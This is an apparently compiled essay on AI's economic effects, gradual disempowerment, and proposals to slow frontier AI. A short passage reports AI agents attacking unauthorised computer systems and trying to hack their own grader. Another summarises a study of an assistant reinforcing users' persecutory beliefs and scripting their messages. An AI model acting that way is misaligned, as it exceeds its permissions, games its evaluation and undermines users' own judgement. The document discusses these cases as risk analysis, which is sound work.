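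Workers' share of national income has fallen, but AI is unlikely to be the main reason. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, 2026). The annual figure has not been below half since records began in 1929. But the share was about 58% in 1970, and most of the decline since then came before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that firms had adjusted through hiring, not basic pay.

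Students have reacted more quickly than employers. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in these programmes fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026, and by 18% over two years. Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over the same two years. Fear of AI is a plausible cause, but enrolment also dropped sharply after the dot-com crash of 2000, and graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, who need visas. The shift is a helpful adjustment if students are right about AI, because it happens before they have spent four years learning the wrong skills, but if they are wrong, employers will be short of programmers around 2030.

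### Beside earlier rates of job loss

The table compares these figures with the earlier changes described above. Each rate is the number of jobs or workers affected per year, divided by the size of the workforce.

| Change | Calculation | Share of workers a year |
|---|---|---|
| British workers leaving farming, 1801–51 | 14 percentage points ÷ 50 years | 0.3% |
| South Korean workers leaving farming, 1963–90 | 45 points ÷ 27 years | 1.7% |
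| China shock in the US, 1999–2011 | up to 2 million ÷ 137 million ÷ 12 years | 0.1% |
| Great Recession in the US | 8 million ÷ 138 million ÷ 2 years | 2.9% |
| Announced US job cuts blamed on AI, 2026 | 142,393 in 11 months, or 155,000 a year ÷ 160 million | 0.1% |
| Missing jobs for workers aged 22–25, 2022–26 | at most 1.2% of all jobs ÷ 3.6 years | 0.3% |
| Job losses to AI that US workers report, 2023–26 | 3% ÷ 3.6 years | 0.8% |
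| Goldman Sachs forecast, if spread over ten years | 6% to 7% ÷ 10 years | 0.6% to 0.7% |
| Amodei's lower forecast | 10 million ÷ 160 million ÷ 1 to 5 years | 1.3% to 6.3% |

The estimate of missing jobs is based on the assumption that AI caused the whole gap. Exposed occupations employed 57% of the youngest workers in 2022, and their growth fell 21 percentage points behind, a shortfall equal to 12% of that age group's jobs. Because the group makes up less than a tenth of the sample, the shortfall is at most 1.2% of all jobs.

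By any of these measures, AI is removing jobs much more slowly than the Great Recession did. But the China shock did lasting damage in the places it hit, even though it removed only about 170,000 jobs a year nationally, close to the number of cuts that employers now blame on AI. So far, AI has affected young workers and certain occupations more than particular towns. Young people can usually change careers more easily than a 50-year-old furniture maker can, though a bad start can lower their pay for years.

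The South Korean figure also doesn't measure how fast workers were displaced, because farming shrank largely through farmers' children taking other work. If AI continues to act mainly through hiring, its effects will resemble this kind of change more than a wave of layoffs, and the outcome will depend on whether young people can find better work elsewhere.

### Who could adapt

If layoffs spread, some groups are much better placed to adapt than others. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores 356 occupations, covering 96% of the workforce, on their workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job opportunities. About 70% of the workers most exposed to AI are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt (the counts differ slightly between versions of the paper). Programmers and managers, for example, tend to have savings and live in cities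 with many employers.

But 6.1 million US workers, about 4% of the workforce, are highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt if they lose their jobs, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Most do clerical and administrative work, and 86% are women.

A fair test of absorptive capacity needs a measure like this one, calculated before any large displacement. If the idea is right, office clerks who lose their jobs to AI should suffer more than programmers who do. The index has three weaknesses as a forecast. It scores occupations, so it misses individual circumstances such as a programmer's debts or a clerk's rich spouse. It also treats skills as transferable if other occupations use them now, but AI may reach those occupations too. And it covers people who already have jobs, while the clearest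 losses so far are among people who weren't hired.

### No visible effect on deaths or unrest

No study has shown that AI has changed the rate of death, addiction, mental illness or civil unrest in any country. Lawsuits over suicides by chatbot users make claims about individual cases, which national rates could not confirm or refute.

Even a real effect on mortality would be too small to detect in national death totals. Suppose employers in the United States displace 155,000 people a year because of AI. If, as in the earlier example of a recession, 4 in every 1,000 would normally die in a year and losing a job raises that risk by 75%, there would be about 470 additional deaths in the first year. About three million Americans die annually. Using workers' own reports of job losses, the figure would be about 4,000, or 0.13% of all deaths. Other changes are much larger. For example, American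 overdose deaths fell by about a quarter in 2024, for reasons unrelated to AI.

It is also too early to tell how AI will eventually affect health, so the lack of any sign by 2026 is almost no evidence either way. The effect of car plant closures on opioid deaths took five years to peak, and the Pennsylvania steelworkers were still dying at higher rates after 20 years.

Political resistance has appeared sooner, though it is mostly to the building of data centres. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Developers cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. Residents object to noise, water use and electricity prices as well as to AI, so this is closer to an ordinary planning dispute than to the Swing riots, but it can slow AI in the same way.

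### Whether diffusion has its own speed limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast laboratories improve it. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. They argue that diffusion can go only as fast as people learn, firms reorganise and laws adapt.

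"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when its developer tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A hospital that has had this experience will not install the next tool quickly.

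Cunningham and colleagues study whether AI capabilities could accelerate because AI systems are helping to build their successors. They measure capability with an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. In their model, making AI research 15% more productive eventually raises the next models' score by about one point. Progress therefore accelerates by itself if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That is about 9% a point, and the engineers probably overestimated. The effect is not yet strong enough for progress to accelerate by itself, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

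If progress did accelerate, they think the costs of transition would plausibly rise with its speed, because workers and institutions would have less time to adjust. This is a hypothesis, not a result of their model. Their example is the China shock, which some economists read this way, but studies of that shock mostly measure its size, not its speed.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about the pace of deployment, and Cunningham and colleagues mainly about the pace of capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to improve first at tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, and more slowly at messier work, and they acknowledge that politics could delay deployment. The main question is whether faster capability gains would speed up deployment. So far they have not done much to speed it up, judging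 by the employment gap for young workers, which has widened at a fairly steady rate while AI has improved enormously.

But that is less than four years of data, and the historical argument has a weak point. Electrification was slow partly because engineers and managers, who were in limited supply, had to redesign each factory. Electric motors could not do that work, but AI agents may be able to write the software, move the data and train the staff that a firm needs to use AI. Regulation, trust and the need for someone to take responsibility would still slow deployment, but these limits depend on choices that governments and firms can change.

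### What experts expect and the public wants

Experts also expect AI to be capable of doing human work long before it actually does all of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour only by 2116. A year earlier, the median forecasts were 2060 and 2164.

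That 69-year gap suggests that most researchers expect a long delay between capability and use. But it is too large to take literally, because the two questions are nearly equivalent, and changes in wording alone moved answers by 10 to 15 years. The survey is also old for this field. Sarma and colleagues note that prediction markets, and models based on growth in computing power, now put human-level AI in the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expect it within one to four years.

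Most Americans who have a view on the pace of AI want it to be slower. In a 2023 YouGov poll of voters for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, 72% preferred to slow down AI development and 8% to speed it up. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. The Gallup question measures support for safety rules as much as for a slower pace. Neither question distinguished between slowing the building of more capable systems and slowing their spread through workplaces, and someone who uses a chatbot every day could reasonably want to slow only the building.

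## Gradual disempowerment and the pace of AI

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that humanity could lose control of its future in this way, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. People notice when they lose a job, but they may not notice if their government, their employer and the media they follow slowly come to need them less. Slowing AI down would give people more time to prevent this loss of influence, but may also make it harder to notice.

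### Why institutions serve people

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. Firms need workers and customers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence, together with voting, keeps large institutions roughly in line with what people want. If AI can do the work, fight the wars and write most of what people read, institutions can neglect people without losing much.

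*Gradual disempowerment*, a summary by the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes how this might begin. A financial firm whose AI trades better than people do makes more money, so its competitors buy similar systems. A politician with AI advisers wins an election, and rivals copy the method. None of them feels any loss, but years later a company board that overrules its AI may see the share price fall sharply, and officials may no longer understand the systems running public services well enough to change them.

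A loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely. If wages disappear, people come to depend on the state for income, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. The owners of AI can spend their profits on lobbying, and AI-made media can shape what voters ask for. In the past, a society whose beliefs stopped people from working fell behind its neighbours, which limited how far a culture could drift toward such beliefs. If machines do the work, harmful beliefs could spread without making a society fall behind.

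The idea that governments look after people because they need them is plausible but hard to prove. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in a 2025 interview that democracy spread because countries with free, educated citizens had stronger armies and economies. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, draws a comparison with states that depend on oil revenue and so have little reason to serve their citizens. The paper exaggerates in claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway also earns a great deal from oil but is still a democracy, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. Institutions can therefore outlast the need that helped create them. But most adults in Norway still work and pay taxes, whereas AI could leave a country with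 hardly anyone who does.

### Everyone, or nearly everyone

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, doubts that all humans would lose influence. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. These owners would also decide which culture to pay for. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and these leaders are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power while AI remains under control is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

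One reply is that formal owners and rulers do not always stay in charge. Duvenaud cites English landowners, who had land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and kings who became figureheads. Another reply is that good advice may not produce agreement. In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors imagines local governments in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The governments might still fail to stop the race, because cleverer negotiators can also make cleverer threats. The co-author is unsure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter together.

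For most people, it would make little difference whether a few owners or nobody ended up in control. But it would affect the politics of how fast AI advances, because a small group that gains power from AI has a reason to oppose slowing it down.

### Would people notice a slow loss?

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a sudden takeover because people can study it as it happens and respond with the help of better AI. In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit describes leaving the problem to future AI as a common way of avoiding it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not notice small reductions in human control until they have given up their authority.

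Which of them is right depends on what makes people react. Suppose a government gradually hands its decisions to AI, and the change becomes irreversible when AI makes 60% of them. Suppose also that people need eight years to organise a response once they notice.

| Invented example | Fast: 6 percentage points a year | Slow: 2 percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Change becomes irreversible | After 10 years | After 30 years |
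| If people notice when AI makes 30% of decisions | 5 years left, too few | 15 years left, enough |
| If people notice only changes faster than 4 points a year | 9 years left after the first year, enough | They never notice |

A slower pace is safer if people react to how much influence they have lost, but more dangerous if they react to how quickly they are losing it.

Both possibilities have some historical support. Death rates among middle-aged white Americans had been rising for more than a decade before Case and Deaton drew attention to them in 2015, and deaths are much easier to count than influence. English landowners, by contrast, could see industry growing for decades. They used their dominance of Parliament to keep grain prices high but still lost their leading position, so noticing a slow change was not enough to stop it. The monarchy's decline was not quiet either, since it involved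 a civil war, the execution of one king and the overthrow of another.

Fast change seems to provoke resistance. East Germans protested against the Treuhand, for example, but its sales of state-owned firms went ahead. A fast shock may therefore alarm people without leaving them enough time to act.

None of these cases compares the same loss at two speeds. A better test would randomly assign similar public agencies that plan to hand the same decisions to AI to do it over either one year or five. Researchers would regularly ask staff and the public how much say they had, and at the end check whether the staff could take the decisions back. If people in the slow group objected only after AI had taken over a larger share of decisions, or never objected, slow change would be making the loss harder to notice. If both groups objected once AI had taken over the same share, the slow group would have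 more time to respond.

### Resistance and its deadline

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards disaster almost without opposition. All the feedback loops they describe worsen the loss of human influence. Jedlička expects people to organise, especially since many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals. Hollywood writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Countries would also diverge, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly.

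Jedlička also thinks the upheaval could come before the technology does. If enough people believe that AI is about to make them powerless, they may revolt or elect governments that stop it. A forecast of disempowerment could then prevent it from happening. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

This is a strong objection to the claim that people would lose power smoothly. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they would eventually lose it, because the corrections Jedlička describes mostly work when institutions need people, and AI would remove that need. The writers' strike succeeded because studios still needed writers. Duvenaud argued that if 30% or 40% of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, governments might restrict protest to avoid collapse, and would no longer need to let people move around freely to get to their jobs. Wiblin saw a tension between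 people losing power and having more time, and AI, to make trouble. Duvenaud replied that this was why governments would crack down.

Nobody can test that forecast yet, but Jedlička grants part of it. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and a long, quiet decline could come before a sudden revolt. If the revolt came late, the government might no longer need the people taking part, so resistance is likely to work best early.

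Slower progress in AI capabilities would extend this early period, but slower deployment might not, because workers' bargaining power depends on how easily an employer could replace them as well as how many it has already replaced. If AI could already do most of a hospital's work, nurses might keep their jobs for years, but threatening to strike would no longer win them much. They would keep some power as long as installing the AI took longer than the hospital could survive a strike.

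### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for an individual form of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written the paper on gradual disempowerment. By their definition, people are disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. Conversations seldom show what someone does afterwards, so an automated tool mainly rated each one for its potential to cause these problems.

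Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In some, the AI confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and told them when to send them, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Some users later regretted sending what the AI had written.

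Even a low rate can affect many people. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, and one in 1,000 conversations carried a severe risk, there would be 800,000 such conversations weekly. That is only a rough upper limit for this kind of risk, since the rate in the study was lower and people may use ChatGPT differently.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, though it may be partly because different kinds of people were giving ratings. Users approved of these conversations more often than average. This is some of the best evidence that people can lose some control without feeling alarmed, but the ratings cover only single conversations, and some people later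 changed their minds.

The study provides little evidence about whether society as a whole is losing influence. By its definition, a well-informed citizen of a dictatorship who lives by her own values is empowered, even though she has no say in government. Someone misled by a chatbot about their partner counts as disempowered, but may have as much political influence as anyone else.

Individual effects could still add up, though the study did not measure whether they do. In one of its examples, a person asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear a forest, and sends a text that does not reflect their views. Such errors will partly cancel out if they run in different directions, but if most people use the same few AI models, the comments could all lean the same way and give officials a false picture of what the public wants.

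### Better warning signs than deaths or unrest

People could be healthy, well paid and calm while they lose influence. Duvenaud expects that life might look good for a long time, with cheap goods and comfortable homes, before people have to compete with machines for land or energy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise describes a future in which people stay numerous and prosperous but permanently lose any real influence. Today, Saudi citizens live about as long as Americans but cannot vote out their government.

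Mortality could also rise too late to serve as a warning. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably meet them. One way to lose it is to rely on indicators that change only after the damage is done. If a government began to neglect people because it no longer needed them, deaths might not rise until those people had lost the power to correct it. Unrest is even harder to interpret. People may be quiet because they are content or because they have learned that protest is useless, and they may protest because they still expect the government to listen.

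Figures on AI use have a different weakness because they don't show whether users have lost power. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that a programmer who lets AI write all the code has not necessarily lost power and may be getting more done. The post suggests adding interviews and social science studies to find out what people can still decide.

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, from the American policy research institute RAND, recommends tracking who belongs to "decisive coalitions", the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a matter. Suppose three officials decide benefit claims by majority vote. If AI replaces one of them, every majority still includes a person. Once it replaces a second, the two AI systems can outvote the remaining official. Each change replaces one official, but only the second lets AI decide claims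 without any human agreement, whether the changes happen a month or a decade apart.

RAND also recommends checking whether organisations could return decisions to people. The table adds two measures that follow from the arguments about taxes and elections.

| What to track | Warning sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who can settle a decision | AI systems can do it without any person's agreement | People may approve whatever AI recommends |
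| Ability to go back | Staff cannot run a service without AI | Realistic tests are expensive and disruptive |
| Government revenue | Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages | Norway stayed democratic despite its oil revenue |
| Election promises | Voters keep choosing limits on AI that governments do not carry out | Governments break promises for many reasons |

Duvenaud says that one of his co-authors, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The index will be difficult to build because building it requires establishing what a group of people wants and whether the outcome would have been different if they had wanted something else.

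### Whether slowing down prevents the loss

A slower pace alone would only postpone disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI eventually doing nearly everything people do, better or more cheaply, whether in 2035 or 2075. A commenter on *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects* similarly argues that designing AI to work alongside people might at best delay full automation a bit.

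*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a simulation. In the simulation, visible crises keep drawing money and experts away from slow problems until governments no longer have the skills to overrule AI. Without safeguards, the loss becomes irreversible in 15 to 20 years. Giving people ways to contest decisions and reserving some attention for the most important problems delays that point to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it. These dates follow from the model's assumptions, not data on real governments. Sahoo argues that prevention would take stronger measures, such as protected budgets for long-term problems and a rule that people must deliberate over major decisions.

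A ten-year delay could still help prevent permanent disempowerment if countries used it well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic means of regaining influence. People would need to secure those means while institutions still depend on people, for example by spreading ownership of AI widely or keeping the power to remove a government. *Position* argues for taxing AI early for the same reason, before governments lose their incentive to care about citizens. If courts, schools and ministries instead used the ten years to replace the staff who could run them without AI, disempowerment would come later but be just as hard to reverse.

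## Arguments for and against deliberately slowing AI

The value of slowing AI depends on what people do with the extra time, and those who favor slowing it have three different uses in mind. Some want to give workers, schools and courts longer to adjust. Others want society to learn what harm AI does before everyone depends on it. A third group wants to give engineers time to make the systems safe, so that nobody loses control of them or uses them to build a weapon.

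Different reasons for slowing AI call for slowing different things. Giving workers time to adjust means slowing deployment, because they have to adjust to the AI that employers use. Engineers can study a powerful model only once it exists, and giving them time to do so before a stronger one replaces it means slowing the development of capabilities. Learning about harms may also require slower deployment, but not so slow that the harms go undiscovered. The amount of time needed also differs, since a two-month delay could help a safety team but be too short to help a 50-year-old clerk.

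### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case society needs time "to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", but did not ask for an immediate one. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the text, which does not mention jobs. The signatories' main worry was that AI would soon automate AI research, and that capabilities would then grow too fast for anyone to understand or control. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called for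 coordinated pacing on safety grounds, in a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026).

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing AI down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had told them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

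Both are reasons to make AI safer, not to help people adjust. Amodei lists economic disruption among AI's serious risks and briefly mentions that the public needs time to debate the technology. But according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's separate proposals for workers include wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, none of which would slow AI down.

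In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable but outlined a possible law with two kinds of limit on pace. One is a waiting period before a company may use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The other is a series of capability thresholds. As Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, companies could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

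Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. But Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), and put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Its staff can still use the new model for safety work during the 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only safe thing to do is stop.

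Häggström is right that 14 days is very little by Amodei's own standard, since Amodei thinks safety researchers could greatly reduce the danger with an extra year or two. Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would then add less than three months, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits, because researchers can carry on with the previous model while they wait. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, still expects the 14-day wait to help, because it would stop models from improving one another in a loop that nobody reviews.

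On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable AI becomes compared with people. This would limit the total amount of change more than its pace, and it comes closest to addressing the worry about disempowerment. OpenAI would loosen the limits as safety methods improved, so Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

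By December, Congress also had before it three bills or drafts, all of which would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that AI could go from fully automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything in the same amount of time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares legislators to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because they act so slowly.

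### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists have mostly studied delay as a way to learn about harms. They disagree about whether a society learns more by waiting or by using the technology.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn whether a new technology is dangerous only as time passes. In their model, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to cause a disaster, such as cyberattacks that halt production, and some industries that have switched may then be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. The best policy in the model is to let a few industries switch early and most later, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

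Industries should adopt a new technology more slowly if it improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay forfeits only a small share of them.

Suppose an industry produces 100 a year with the old technology and 110 with the new one. After a disaster, the new one's damage would exceed its output by 20 a year. The old technology improves by 1% a year, and people discount the future at 5%. By Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the industry should switch once the yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster is below 0.32% if the new technology improves by 2% a year, or below 0.22% if it improves by 4%.

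This result holds only if the damage is larger than the benefits. Early on, faster improvement can also favour faster adoption, because it gives the new technology a larger advantage over the old one. The argument also doesn't depend on people needing time to adjust. Acemoglu and Lensman count mass unemployment among the possible disasters, but in their model the damage it does depends on how capable AI is and how many industries use it, not on how quickly they adopted it.

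Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that harms show up only in use. Suppose AI brings benefits worth 1 a year and, if it turns out to be harmful, does damage worth 3 a year. Someone who looked only one year ahead would adopt it if the chance of harm were below a third. But a year of full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and if people can then give it up, they lose only that year. Over two years, ignoring discounting, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below a half. (The formula in Gans's draft has a sign wrong, and would favour adoption whatever the chance of harm.)

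If people can't give AI up after adopting it, full adoption is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 20%. If that chance is one third, they should start at half scale. Much therefore depends on whether a use of AI is reversible. A hospital can switch off a bad diagnostic tool within a day, but a firm that has dismissed its clerks can't easily get them back.

In 1960 an American regulator, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. Meanwhile pregnant women in West Germany and dozens of other countries took it, and about 10,000 children, very few of them American, were born with severe defects. The delay worked because doctors abroad discovered the harm after patients had taken the drug. If every country had waited and run no further tests, nobody would have discovered it.

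AI's social harms may appear only after it has been in use for some time. Opioid deaths kept rising for five years after car plants closed, so a government that checked after one year would have missed most of the effect.

### Why a speed limit gives the best guarantee

Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm scales up a technology that it can't scale back, and the technology is either good or bad for society. The firm gains more from success, or suffers less from failure, than everyone else does, so it takes too many risks. It may also know things that the regulator doesn't.

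An adaptive speed limit caps the scale of the technology in each period, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives. The right cap is the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes and pays no tax.

Imagine an AI system that is equally likely to be good or bad. At full scale, it brings society benefits worth 10 a year if good and does 20 a year of damage if bad. The firm would gain the same 10 but bear only 4 of the damage. After a year, everyone will know whether the system is good or bad.

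| Illustrative example, expected total over two years | Society | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at full scale now | −10 | +6 |
| Wait a year, then launch only if the system is good | +5 | +5 |

Left alone, the firm launches at once. A cap of zero in the first year, lifted if the news is good, gets society 5.

No rule can guarantee society more than this, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no rule can improve on the regulator's own best choice. The cap also never delivers less. A firm that stays below it must have seen bad signs or decided that it was worth waiting for more information. Since the firm likes risk more than society does, anything that persuades it to hold back is an even better reason for society to want it to. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that every other rule with the same guarantee, unlike an adaptive speed limit, would at some point give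 the regulator a reason to change it, and firms could then try to influence the next version.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to cases where the danger shrinks over time because researchers find technical fixes or governments build institutions. Waiting then has a second benefit, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. Of these models, this one comes closest to covering social adjustment.

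The proof supports a type of rule but not a specific number, because the cap depends on the regulator's own estimate of the danger. That estimate could be badly wrong, and the model has only one firm and no foreign rivals. The proof does not support a fixed cap such as Nardo's, which would not change with the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think the six-month pause demanded in a 2023 open letter was premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and building them taught people a great deal. In June 2026 they wrote that AI might still be some distance from needing any limit.

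### How much safety a delay buys

For people who worry about losing control of AI, the value of delay depends on how much safer researchers can make AI in that time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. In the model, the government promises that the chance of a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, will never exceed roughly 1% a month. It also promises that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't overtake.

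In Gan's illustrative scenario, the most capable system would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did any safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months using all the company's computers, and the whole task takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months, which is the 18 months that development takes at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. The government can keep its promises on both the ceiling and the delay only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

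Gan proposes doing safety research first and then developing AI at the original speed, up to a year late. In the scenario, a company's computing power quadruples every year. By starting a year late, it can do the same capability research with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use the rest for safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers would have no service for the first two years and would lose 13% of the service's value over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the company could start with 7.5 months of safety work instead, and customers would lose 4.1%.

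The 75% risk comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and many researchers would put it far lower. Gan's distinction between two sources of danger is useful whatever the numbers are. A powerful system is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and building a stronger one adds risk at each step, however long the step takes. A company that goes half as fast takes the same steps and spends twice as long with each system. Slowing down therefore makes a catastrophe more likely unless the company does more safety research in that time.

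### Lives and growth

One argument against slowing AI is that, if it can cure diseases, people will die waiting for those cures. Amodei makes this argument even though he wants to slow down. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million more deaths. That is more than half of the ten million excess deaths that Cornia estimates for the whole post-communist crisis of the 1990s.

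Delaying stronger AI by a year would delay some cures by less than a year, because medical researchers could keep using the models they have and new drugs would still need years of trials. A short ban on using a new model to build its successor would hardly affect medicine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the case for haste in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without it. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, they would live for about 1,400 years. Anyone who cared only about the length of their own life should then accept up to a 97% chance of catastrophe, because 3% of 1,400 years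 is still more than 40 years.

That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but most people who want to slow down would like to build it later. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, each person who dies waiting loses an 80% chance of a very long life. In this simplified version of the argument, waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points (80% of 0.75%). A year of productive research would easily do that, but a year in which companies just stopped work might not.

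Bostrom finds that it is often best to move quickly until the systems are nearly ready and then pause briefly before using them fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Amodei similarly thinks that pausing in 2023, as some had proposed, would have achieved little, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

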